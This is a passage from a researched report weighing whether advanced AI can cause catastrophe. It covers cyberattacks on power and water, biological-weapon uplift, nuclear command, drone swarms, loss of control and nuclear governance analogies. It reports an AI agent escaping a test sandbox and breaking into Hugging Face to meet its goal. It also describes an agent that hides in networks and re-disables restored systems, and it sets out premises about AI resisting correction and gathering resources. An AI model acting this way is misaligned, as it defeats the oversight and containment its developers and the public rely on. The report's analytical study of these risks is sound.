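Dubber and Lazar reply that hackers have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. An agent could also install itself fully only where it found idle AI chips and leave tiny programs elsewhere. They admit that splitting a model across distant machines slows it down, but think well-funded states could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

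The examples of stolen data support only part of this. A thief has to go unnoticed only until the copying ends, but a hidden model has to go unnoticed for as long as it runs, using expensive chips and electricity that somebody else is paying for. A more likely design is a handful of full copies that write small, fast worms and send them out. This system would be easier to destroy than the agent Dubber and Lazar describe, because defenders would have fewer full copies to find, but it could do most of its damage before they found them.

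### Cutting off power and water

Wiping computers rarely kills people directly, so a mass-casualty attack would have to reach the machinery that supplies electricity and water. AI models have begun to reach such machinery in simulations. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

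Real attacks on utilities have been small. According to the Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, Iranian hackers shut down a minor British power plant for several days, but little damage followed. McDonnell (2026) reported in March that the American grid had avoided a large-scale breach (*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a grid attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for a week to do $100 billion of damage, or about $143 per person per day. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record.

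The Texas blackout of February 2021 gives a rough rate for deaths. About ten million people lost power, many of them for around three days in freezing weather, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm, or about eight deaths per million people per day. The table below extends both rates to three of the thresholds for catastrophe, using $200 billion for OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" of dollars and 2,000 for its "thousands" of deaths.

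| Threshold | Blackout that would cost that much | Blackout that would kill that many |
|---|---|---|
| California's law: $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured | 1 million people for a week | 900,000 people for a week |
| OpenAI: $200 billion or 2,000 deaths | 100 million people for two weeks | 35 million people for a week |
| Clear global catastrophe: $10 trillion or 10 million deaths | The whole United States for about seven months | The whole world for about five months |

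The bottom row probably overstates how hard it would be to cause a catastrophe. Deaths per day would rise steeply once hospitals ran out of fuel, pumps stopped supplying water and shops ran out of food, and costs would rise too. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes a scenario from Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million Americans lose power and losses reach as much as $1 trillion, which is still only a tenth of $10 trillion.

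Water failures would kill faster, because people survive only a few days without drinking. But the United States has about 50,000 separate community water systems, and an attacker would have to disable each one or cut the power to its pumps. Tankers and bottled water can supply a city for a while, but not half a continent. A long power failure is therefore the most plausible way to cut off water over a large region.

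GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make it easy to cause $100 billion in damage by attacking the grid. The hard part is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets at once. This is reassuring about lone hackers today but less so about the future, because many copies of an AI agent can work well in parallel.

The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation restrains them. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, says the United States would not necessarily limit its response to cyberspace. He also raises the possibility that a state that has secretly entered another country's food or water systems might lose control of its AI agent there and cause an outage by accident, which the threat of retaliation can't deter.

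### Would the damage last?

Johansmeyer (2025) points out that victims can usually repair the damage from a cyberattack. He also compares past blackouts and finds that they did not lead to serious civil unrest.

Recovery sometimes depends on luck. NotPetya nearly wiped all the data of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. One crucial backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the computer holding it offline before the worm arrived. An attacker who planned ahead would target the backups first. Physical damage takes far longer to repair than lost data, because the largest transformers on a power grid are made to order and can take more than a year to replace.

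Dubber and Lazar's strongest argument here is that an agent that stayed hidden in the network could shut systems down again each time engineers restored them. They recommend old remedies, such as separating networks, keeping manual controls and storing important records offline. These would help against any attacker, but many operators have put them off because of the cost. Governments also need to improve, as CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that American agencies coordinated poorly even during smaller attacks.

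### A threshold for risk instead of ability

A model's test scores aren't enough to estimate how likely a disaster is, because that also depends on attackers, safeguards and repairs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, criticises AI companies for setting cyber thresholds that rest mostly on a model's abilities and have little connection to evidence about harm. It proposes calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which each fact's probability depends on the facts that influence it. New evidence about one fact can change the probabilities of the others.

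A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that attackers have a model that can write powerful worms, and a 60 percent chance that most users install security updates quickly. The yearly chance of a $10 billion worm depends on both:

| | Updates are quick | Updates are slow |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have the model | 8% | 20% |
| Attackers don't have it | 2% | 5% |

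If attackers have the model, the average risk is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 20 = 12.8 percent. If they don't, it is 3.2 percent. The overall risk is therefore

0.3 × 12.8 + 0.7 × 3.2 ≈ 6.1 percent.

Now a model that attackers can obtain passes a hard test. Suppose a truly dangerous model would pass 90 percent of the time, and a less dangerous one would pass 30 percent of the time because the test has no active defenders. The chance that attackers have a dangerous model rises to

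(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56 percent,

and the risk of the worm rises to 8.6 percent. If a government had set its limit at 8 percent, the test result would call for action. It could restrict the model, or it could raise the chance of quick updates from 60 to 90 percent, which would bring the risk back down to 6.2 percent. A threshold based only on the test score would miss the second option.

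Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, but don't propose a final threshold. To judge how much harm AI adds, analysts also need to know how much there was before, and *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) compiles a baseline for this purpose. The method works best for frequent crimes like phishing, where new data can correct a bad guess. It is less reliable for disasters that have never happened, partly because a network can't include a route nobody has thought of.

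### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

AI that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maker, who can then fix them for everyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Transformer that this will favour defenders in the long run, because developers will eventually use AI to remove flaws before they release a product. There is some evidence for his view. CSIS's *Who Pays?* cites Anthropic's report that companies using its Mythos model found more than 10,000 flaws within a month of its release.

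But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Halstead and Righetti think that users of popular software now take between two weeks and three months to install 90 percent of updates. AI speeds up finding flaws, writing attacks and writing fixes much more than it speeds up installation. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect each big advance in AI to raise the risk of worms for up to about three months, and defenders to start benefiting after 6 to 12 months as new software replaces old.

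Open-weight models give defenders less time. Britain's cyber centre estimates that these models are 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. If defenders get access to a closed model on its release day, attackers could have an unrestricted equivalent up to eight months before the safer software arrives. Power and water plants may be exposed for much longer, since some of their equipment is decades old and can't be updated.

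So Schneier is probably right about new software, and the next few years are still likely to be more dangerous than the last few.

### Economic damage, deaths and extinction

Autonomous cyber systems can be a main cause of economic disasters large enough to meet the state laws' thresholds. People with far simpler tools have already done more than $1 billion of damage about once every eight years, and AI is making such attacks cheaper and available to more people. A worst-case worm would do $150 billion of damage, which is close to OpenAI's threshold but only 1.5 percent of the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, so on present evidence these systems fall below the global threshold. A persistent agent that kept the power off across several rich countries for months could change that conclusion, but nobody has shown that such an agent is feasible.

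A cyberattack is more likely to contribute to mass casualties than to cause them alone. Killing 10 million people by cyberattack alone would take a blackout far longer and wider than any in history. An attack could more easily worsen an existing disaster, for example by closing hospitals during a pandemic. Cyberattacks could also help start a nuclear war. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, told Axios that he worries about AI systems that both carry out and detect attacks, then report to people who may trust the machines too much. An intruder in an early-warning network might make a false missile appear on radar. This risk is probably small because governments guard those networks unusually well, but an accidental blackout during a crisis could help start a war without anyone breaking into them.

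Cyberattacks are not severe enough to cause human extinction, because they do not change soil, rain or sunlight, and about 700 million people already live without electricity.

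## Whether advanced AI counts as a catastrophic technology

The same AI model can help a chemist find a drug, an officer sort satellite pictures and a criminal break into a bank. In a 2022 study of military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke described AI as a broad family of techniques with many uses. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, what people use it for and how much it does without supervision, so a single verdict on all AI would not be very informative.

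It makes more sense to judge each route to catastrophe separately. Besides forgery and cyberattack, the main candidates are help with biological weapons, AI in nuclear command, swarms of autonomous weapons, and an AI system that escapes human control.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for a counterexample among scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not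 whether it would try, and excluded any disaster that left survivors who could rebuild the population.

They found no way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. A nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, and fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 830,000 people, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of germs might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. The researchers could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to the full report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

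Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might refute their hypothesis, although they could not say what AI would contribute.

That plan would be very hard to keep secret. Releasing 300 million tonnes over twenty years means releasing 15 million tonnes a year. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned gas of about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than a thousandth of the plan's annual release.

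Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger.

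### Would an AI need to kill everyone quickly?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because people who seize power rarely kill the whole population first. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

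This is a good objection, because two of RAND's main obstacles matter mostly in a quick attack. An AI in control could spend decades searching for isolated communities. It could also have people maintain its data centres until they had built machines to replace themselves.

But the Rotterdam example makes taking control look too easy. The bombing worked because a German army had already invaded and could destroy more cities. An AI would need a comparable means of coercion, or enough human supporters to supply it. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate public opinion, or steal money and hire people. Those are plausible ways to start, but governments are used to suppressing armed groups that have money and followers.

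The objection also leaves open why an AI in control would want people dead, but a catastrophe may not require that motive. Under the broader definitions that Greaves discusses, a permanent loss of human control could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

### Help with biological weapons

Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is also needed to make a vaccine. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people who work on the risk of biological weapons often mention Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo's trains in 1995. The cult had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. The worry is that an AI adviser might supply what such a group lacks.

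*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of this idea. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks.

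That is somewhat reassuring, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial also didn't test whether people could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project.

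The models are also out of date. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reexamines the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones, so only 29 had a plan that could work. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41 percent of those with a workable plan but only 21 percent of the original 56. Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that had looked like poor laboratory skills, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41 percent may overstate how well the average beginner would do at the bench, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful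 there.

AI helps much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when a beginner used them.

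The disagreement is now mostly about how much protection the physical work provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that it provides little, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. But MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that many scientists think existing precautions are sufficient. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also points out that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

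Even modest help could matter. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people is 0.1 percent, and AI multiplies it by 1.4. The extra 0.04 percentage points would average

0.0004 × 10,000,000 = 4,000 deaths a year.

The 0.1 percent is invented, and a factor measured on laboratory tasks need not apply to a whole attack. AI may also prevent deaths by speeding up vaccine development. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million in government funding, is meant to pursue both aims, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. On present evidence, AI is a contributing cause of biological catastrophe, and newer models probably contribute more than those in Hong's trial.

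### AI in nuclear command and warning

Nuclear command systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. American early warning already relies on partly automated technology to detect and track missiles. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) expects AI to affect how officers process and check that information. AI in nuclear command is not a priority for now, and Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence and office work. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

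Much of the public alarm comes from simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading AI models made the decisions in imaginary nuclear crises. AI Frontiers reports that the models turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, but considers the result largely irrelevant because no leader would give a model that power. Enemies could feed an AI false data, and there is no nuclear war it could learn from. American law also calls for a human in the decision. Above all, political leaders trust their own judgement and guard their authority. China's military has published more than 9,000 AI-related requests, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

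This is convincing about a leader who is alive and able to decide, but less so about one who expects to be killed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if an attack destroyed the leadership.

Automation might also make nuclear threats more believable, because a leader could no longer back down. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and 1,000 citizens, as described in Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear weapons. The politicians were about 9 percent more likely to favour backing down when a machine would carry out the threat. The effect is moderate, but it gives a reckless government a reason to automate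 its threats or pretend it has done so.

AI Frontiers argues that people remain the real danger, partly because of how they think about the AI race. China has deterred the United States for decades with far fewer warheads, but leaders seem to believe that whoever falls behind in AI loses everything. They also can't count a rival's AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so they may overestimate them. Americans made a similar mistake in the 1950s, when they wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

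A rule that a human must give the order addresses little of this. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions around nuclear forces, so it can shape what the human believes. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack is 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 in 365,000 a day, the chance that an alarm is real is

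(1/365,000) ÷ (1/365,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 2.7 percent.

An officer who hears that a warning system is "99.99 percent accurate" could easily believe that most of its alarms are real. Better AI would reduce false alarms, but even if it halved them, about 95 percent of alarms would still be false. The danger would grow if officers trusted the better system so much that they stopped checking its alarms.

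AI in nuclear command is therefore a contributing cause. Maas and colleagues also judged it much more likely than autonomous weapons to lead to a global catastrophe.

### Swarms of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Campaigners fear swarms of tiny drones, each carrying enough explosive to kill one person. Maas and colleagues discuss an estimate of $100 per drone. If half the drones killed someone and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million, roughly the price of one American nuclear missile with its warheads.

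Maas and colleagues thought in 2022 that drone swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, even though they set the threshold for one at one million deaths. States already had cheaper or more destructive weapons, and terrorists would struggle to prepare an attack of that size in secret. Production was also tiny, with a 2019 forecast putting global purchases at about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

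The production argument has become less convincing. Ukrainian officials say the country made about two million drones in 2024, most of them small attack drones with human pilots. AI Frontiers notes that Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles in the 2026 war and that China's military is pursuing AI-coordinated swarms. Autonomy would also remove the need to train a pilot for each drone.

However, the war in Ukraine suggests that a 50 percent success rate is far too high an estimate, since many drones miss, crash or lose their signal. If one in twenty killed somebody, 10 million deaths would require 200 million drones, which would take 100 years to build at Ukraine's 2024 rate. A million deaths would require ten years of production. Unarmed civilians would be easier targets than soldiers, and a large industrial state could build far more drones than Ukraine, but other countries would probably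 notice the factories.

Swarms alone are still below the threshold of 10 million deaths, but they are much closer to Maas and colleagues' lower threshold than they were in 2022. They could also contribute to a larger disaster by spreading a biological weapon, or by helping a government commit genocide without soldiers who might refuse.

### Losing control of AI

The fear that AI could escape human control rests on a chain of premises:

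1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at planning, science, hacking and persuasion.
2. At least one of these systems will pursue an aim its developers did not intend.
3. It will resist correction and gather resources, because both are useful for almost any aim.
4. People will fail to stop it in time.
5. Once in control, it will kill people or permanently take away their power over their own future.

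The evidence about capability is strong in some fields and incomplete in others. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Sam Altman calls OpenAI's models superhuman in many respects. The article also cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't cause a loss of control, and reports that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. But that report dates from early 2026, and its judgement that AI could not reliably run a whole cyberattack was out of date by December. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long doubted that language models can reach human-level intelligence.

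Like the break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models, an incident at OpenAI shows that models can overstep in pursuit of a task. In July 2026, during a security test, an AI agent escaped from what the company called "a highly isolated environment", reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). According to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), it did so to satisfy the goal of the test. The agent pursued its assigned goal in a way that nobody wanted, which supports the idea that an AI will get around obstacles, including human restrictions. The incident doesn't show that an AI has developed a lasting aim of its own or would resist being switched off. LeCun rejects that part of the argument too, because he sees no reason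 why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate.

The incident is mixed evidence on whether people could stop such a system. OpenAI's isolation measures failed, but Hugging Face contained the attack. Its staff had to analyze it with a Chinese open-weight model because leading American models refused to process the attacker's data. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, says that similar breaches don't require the latest models. If he is right, the attack took less exceptional skill than it appeared to, but more people may soon have agents that can do the same. Nobody has yet had to contain a highly capable AI that was trying to survive.

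Vermeer and the Existential Risk Observatory disagree mainly about what would follow. There is no direct evidence on this, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect any safely.

Small disagreements about the premises produce very different conclusions. If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 50 percent each it is 3 percent, and at 20 percent each it is 0.03 percent. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent and Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun considers AI doom much less likely than nuclear war. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99 percent. If these premises described the only route to catastrophe, he would have to be at least that sure of each one, which the evidence can't support.

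These figures also mix extinction with lesser disasters and often don't specify a time period. A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 1 percent a year, whereas 10 percent by 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year. Hinton himself describes such numbers as wild guesses.

### The six questions for each route

| Question | Biological weapons | Nuclear command | Drone swarms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
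| Can the harm reach 10 million deaths? | Yes | Yes | Only with an enormous arsenal | Yes, up to extinction |
| Does AI suffice alone? | No, someone must make and release a germ | No, it needs nuclear weapons | No, someone must build and arm the drones | Yes, if all five premises hold |
| How does the harm spread? | Infection | Smoke and lost harvests | Drones must reach each target | Copies of the system, and people who help it |
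| How many actors can start it? | Possibly many small groups | Nine governments | A few industrial states | A few developers now, more as open-weight models improve |
| How probable is it per year? | AI's share is unknown | AI's addition to the existing risk is unknown | Very low for now | Estimates range from negligible to near certainty |
| Can society recover? | Probably, though extinction is possible | Uncertain | Probably | Perhaps never |
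| Verdict | Contributing cause | Contributing cause | Below threshold | Main cause if the premises hold, but not with today's systems |

New evidence could change some of these answers quickly. A repeat of Hong's trial with models from late 2026 would show whether better advice now lets beginners complete the physical work. For loss of control, the most important finding would be a model that keeps an unintended aim across many separate tasks and resists attempts to remove it. Successfully detecting and removing such aims would be evidence against this risk, provided that the models could not tell they were being tested.

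## How to tell whether a nuclear lesson carries over to AI

Nuclear-style measures may not work on AI, however dangerous it turns out to be, and researchers disagree about how much of nuclear history applies.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, its institutions or the Cold War. She excluded works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

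The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- the early years of a powerful technology, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and statesmen first argued about controlling the bomb;
- rivalry and strategy between states, including deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, especially the IAEA and arms control treaties;
- safety regulation within one country, with nuclear power and aviation as models.

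Hatz finds that research on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic, whereas most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. That makes sense, because a government can regulate companies at home without a rival's consent. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) describes domestic regulation as the more urgent task, and the harder one.

Critics usually attack the comparison between nuclear technology and AI by listing their differences. Hatz's central finding is that researchers also use the comparison in three ways that don't require close similarity. One is to borrow concepts. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined the theory of nuclear arms races with economists' models of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and its developer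 would wait a year to reduce that to 2 percent. If new safety tools cut the risk to 5 percent today, the developer may release the system at once to stay ahead of a rival, which leaves the risk higher than it would have been without the tools.

Researchers also use nuclear history as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locks in one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

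The third use is to widen the range of options people consider. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy, and between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The idea of an international monopoly on the most powerful AI chips therefore has a serious precedent.

Hatz is right that these uses survive the differences, but they are modest. Governments never adopted the bold plans of the 1940s, so the plans show what people were willing to discuss but not what would have worked. Her selection also favours authors who found lessons in nuclear history, since people who think it irrelevant are unlikely to write about its lessons. The 43 works all draw on a single history, and nobody can rerun it without the NPT to see what difference the treaty made. Anyone who wants to set up an inspectorate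 needs to know whether it would work, and the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter a great deal for that.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the most direct case against the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They begin by comparing the range of uses of the two technologies. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of fission is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, so tight limits on it would also affect hospitals, banks and schools. Klyman and Piliero add that no special "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI.

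Backovsky and Bryson reply in *Going Nuclear?* that the IAEA already deals with many uses of nuclear technology, including medicine, farming and law enforcement. This is true, but inspectors can cope with the variety because the dangerous uses all depend on the same few materials. The reply works for AI only if the dangerous uses of AI also depend on a few shared inputs.

Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ends. The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy doesn't mention enrichment, and Iran and Western governments have argued for more than twenty years about whether the promise covers it. The IAEA classes uranium as "highly enriched" at 20 percent, although nothing in the physics changes abruptly there. People negotiated these lines, and they could negotiate lines for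 AI too. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is an early attempt. AI lines would be harder to apply, because a model's measured abilities depend on the tools it has and how hard the testers try, whereas two laboratories that measure the same uranium sample will get nearly the same answer.

Horowitz and Kahn's second difference is in excludability, the economists' term for how far the owner of a resource can keep others from using it. Fissile material is easy to withhold because few countries can make it. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have taken many of them to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years,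 far below California's threshold. Better bomb designs reduce the uranium needed much more slowly, and physics sets a minimum.

Backovsky and Bryson argue that computation is physical and needs space, energy and machines, which governments can find and protect. This is a good argument about training a model, but it is much weaker once the model exists. Somebody will eventually notice a missing warhead, but a thief can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place, possibly with no sign of the theft. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download it without stealing anything.

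Another difference is that governments own nuclear weapons and keep them under military guard, while companies own AI products and earn money by getting them to as many people as possible. War on the Rocks contrasts an elected president, whom Congress can impeach, with company heads who decide on their own whether to release a model and answer to investors.

Governments can change who controls a technology, and private companies already run most American nuclear power plants under public licences. Klyman and Piliero also suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their own developers. Private ownership is therefore a serious obstacle to making AI companies guard their models like warheads, but a fairly small one to licensing them like nuclear power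 plants.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even a crude one transforms its position. AI is more like electricity or aircraft carriers, because its value rises gradually with its quality. A treaty can therefore simply forbid nuclear weapons, but to forbid "powerful AI", negotiators would have to choose a level of capability and keep revising it.

The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. Japan has no nuclear weapons, yet its plutonium and industry would let it build them much faster than most countries could. Particular AI abilities can also arrive suddenly, as GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardened test network showed. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, although they consider this unproven.

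Exaggerating the similarity can also do harm. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. A government that believes its rival is about to acquire the equivalent of the first atomic bomb has much more reason to hurry than to negotiate.

### Does agreement require a disaster?

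Many critics say nuclear governance was possible only because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused no comparable shock. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises, in Romanian, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the limits of the nuclear model. The essay argues that even the recent cases of AI models escaping their test environments are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure, because they did little large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives.

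Röhrlich considers the usual story about Hiroshima too simple, and the dates support her. The IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing, and the NPT came into force after twenty-five. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested their own bombs. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they couldn't stop the weapons from spreading. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 to limit that spread, but also to promote nuclear power and secure American leadership in it.

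A disaster does not produce agreement quickly, and other motives can help, but governments might not have agreed without a disaster. Every negotiator of the NPT knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but people who negotiate about AI still disagree about whether the worst dangers exist.

### Does the comparison flatter the nuclear record?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also makes a different kind of objection, which would stand even if AI and nuclear technology were alike. It argues that admirers of the nuclear model credit treaties and inspectors with successes that had other causes. In the Russian translation published by Minval, the essay names ten states that gave up or lost nuclear weapons programmes:

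| What ended the programme, according to the essay | States |
|---|---|
| Pressure from the United States, in Libya's case with Britain | South Korea, Taiwan, Libya |
| Israeli air strikes | Iraq, Syria |
| Cost | Sweden, Switzerland |
| Political change at home | Argentina, Brazil, South Africa |

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and got it. China and France, which the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, joined the treaty only in 1992. The essay attributes the absence of nuclear war in large part to luck, citing near misses such as those during the Cuban missile crisis.

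This is a useful correction, but the essay goes too far in places. Iraq started a large secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. International inspectors missed it for years, but uncovered and dismantled it after the Gulf War of 1991. Pressure and treaties also worked together. In the 1970s, the United States pressured South Korea partly to get it to ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975.

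A list of abandoned programmes also leaves out countries that never started one because the treaty reassured them about their neighbours. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, and today nine do. Some of that difference may be due to the treaty, and some to the forecast being too high.

Backovsky and Bryson count nuclear governance among the most successful efforts to control a new technology. They attribute much of the IAEA's effectiveness to its technical skill and political independence. In 2003, its head told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, contradicting the American case for war. An AI agency could copy that independence, which doesn't depend on having a material like uranium to measure. But the United States invaded Iraq anyway, so being independent and right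 was not enough for the agency to stop a determined great power.

### What other technologies suggest

In a 2024 RAND study that Hatz cites, Michael Vermeer also examined the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Engineers run much of the internet through technical standards that companies adopt voluntarily, because a network that can't connect to the others is nearly useless. The same approach could work for AI standards that benefit everyone who adopts them, such as a common label for AI-made images. But voluntary standards do little to stop people who gain from breaking the rules, as computer worms have shown.

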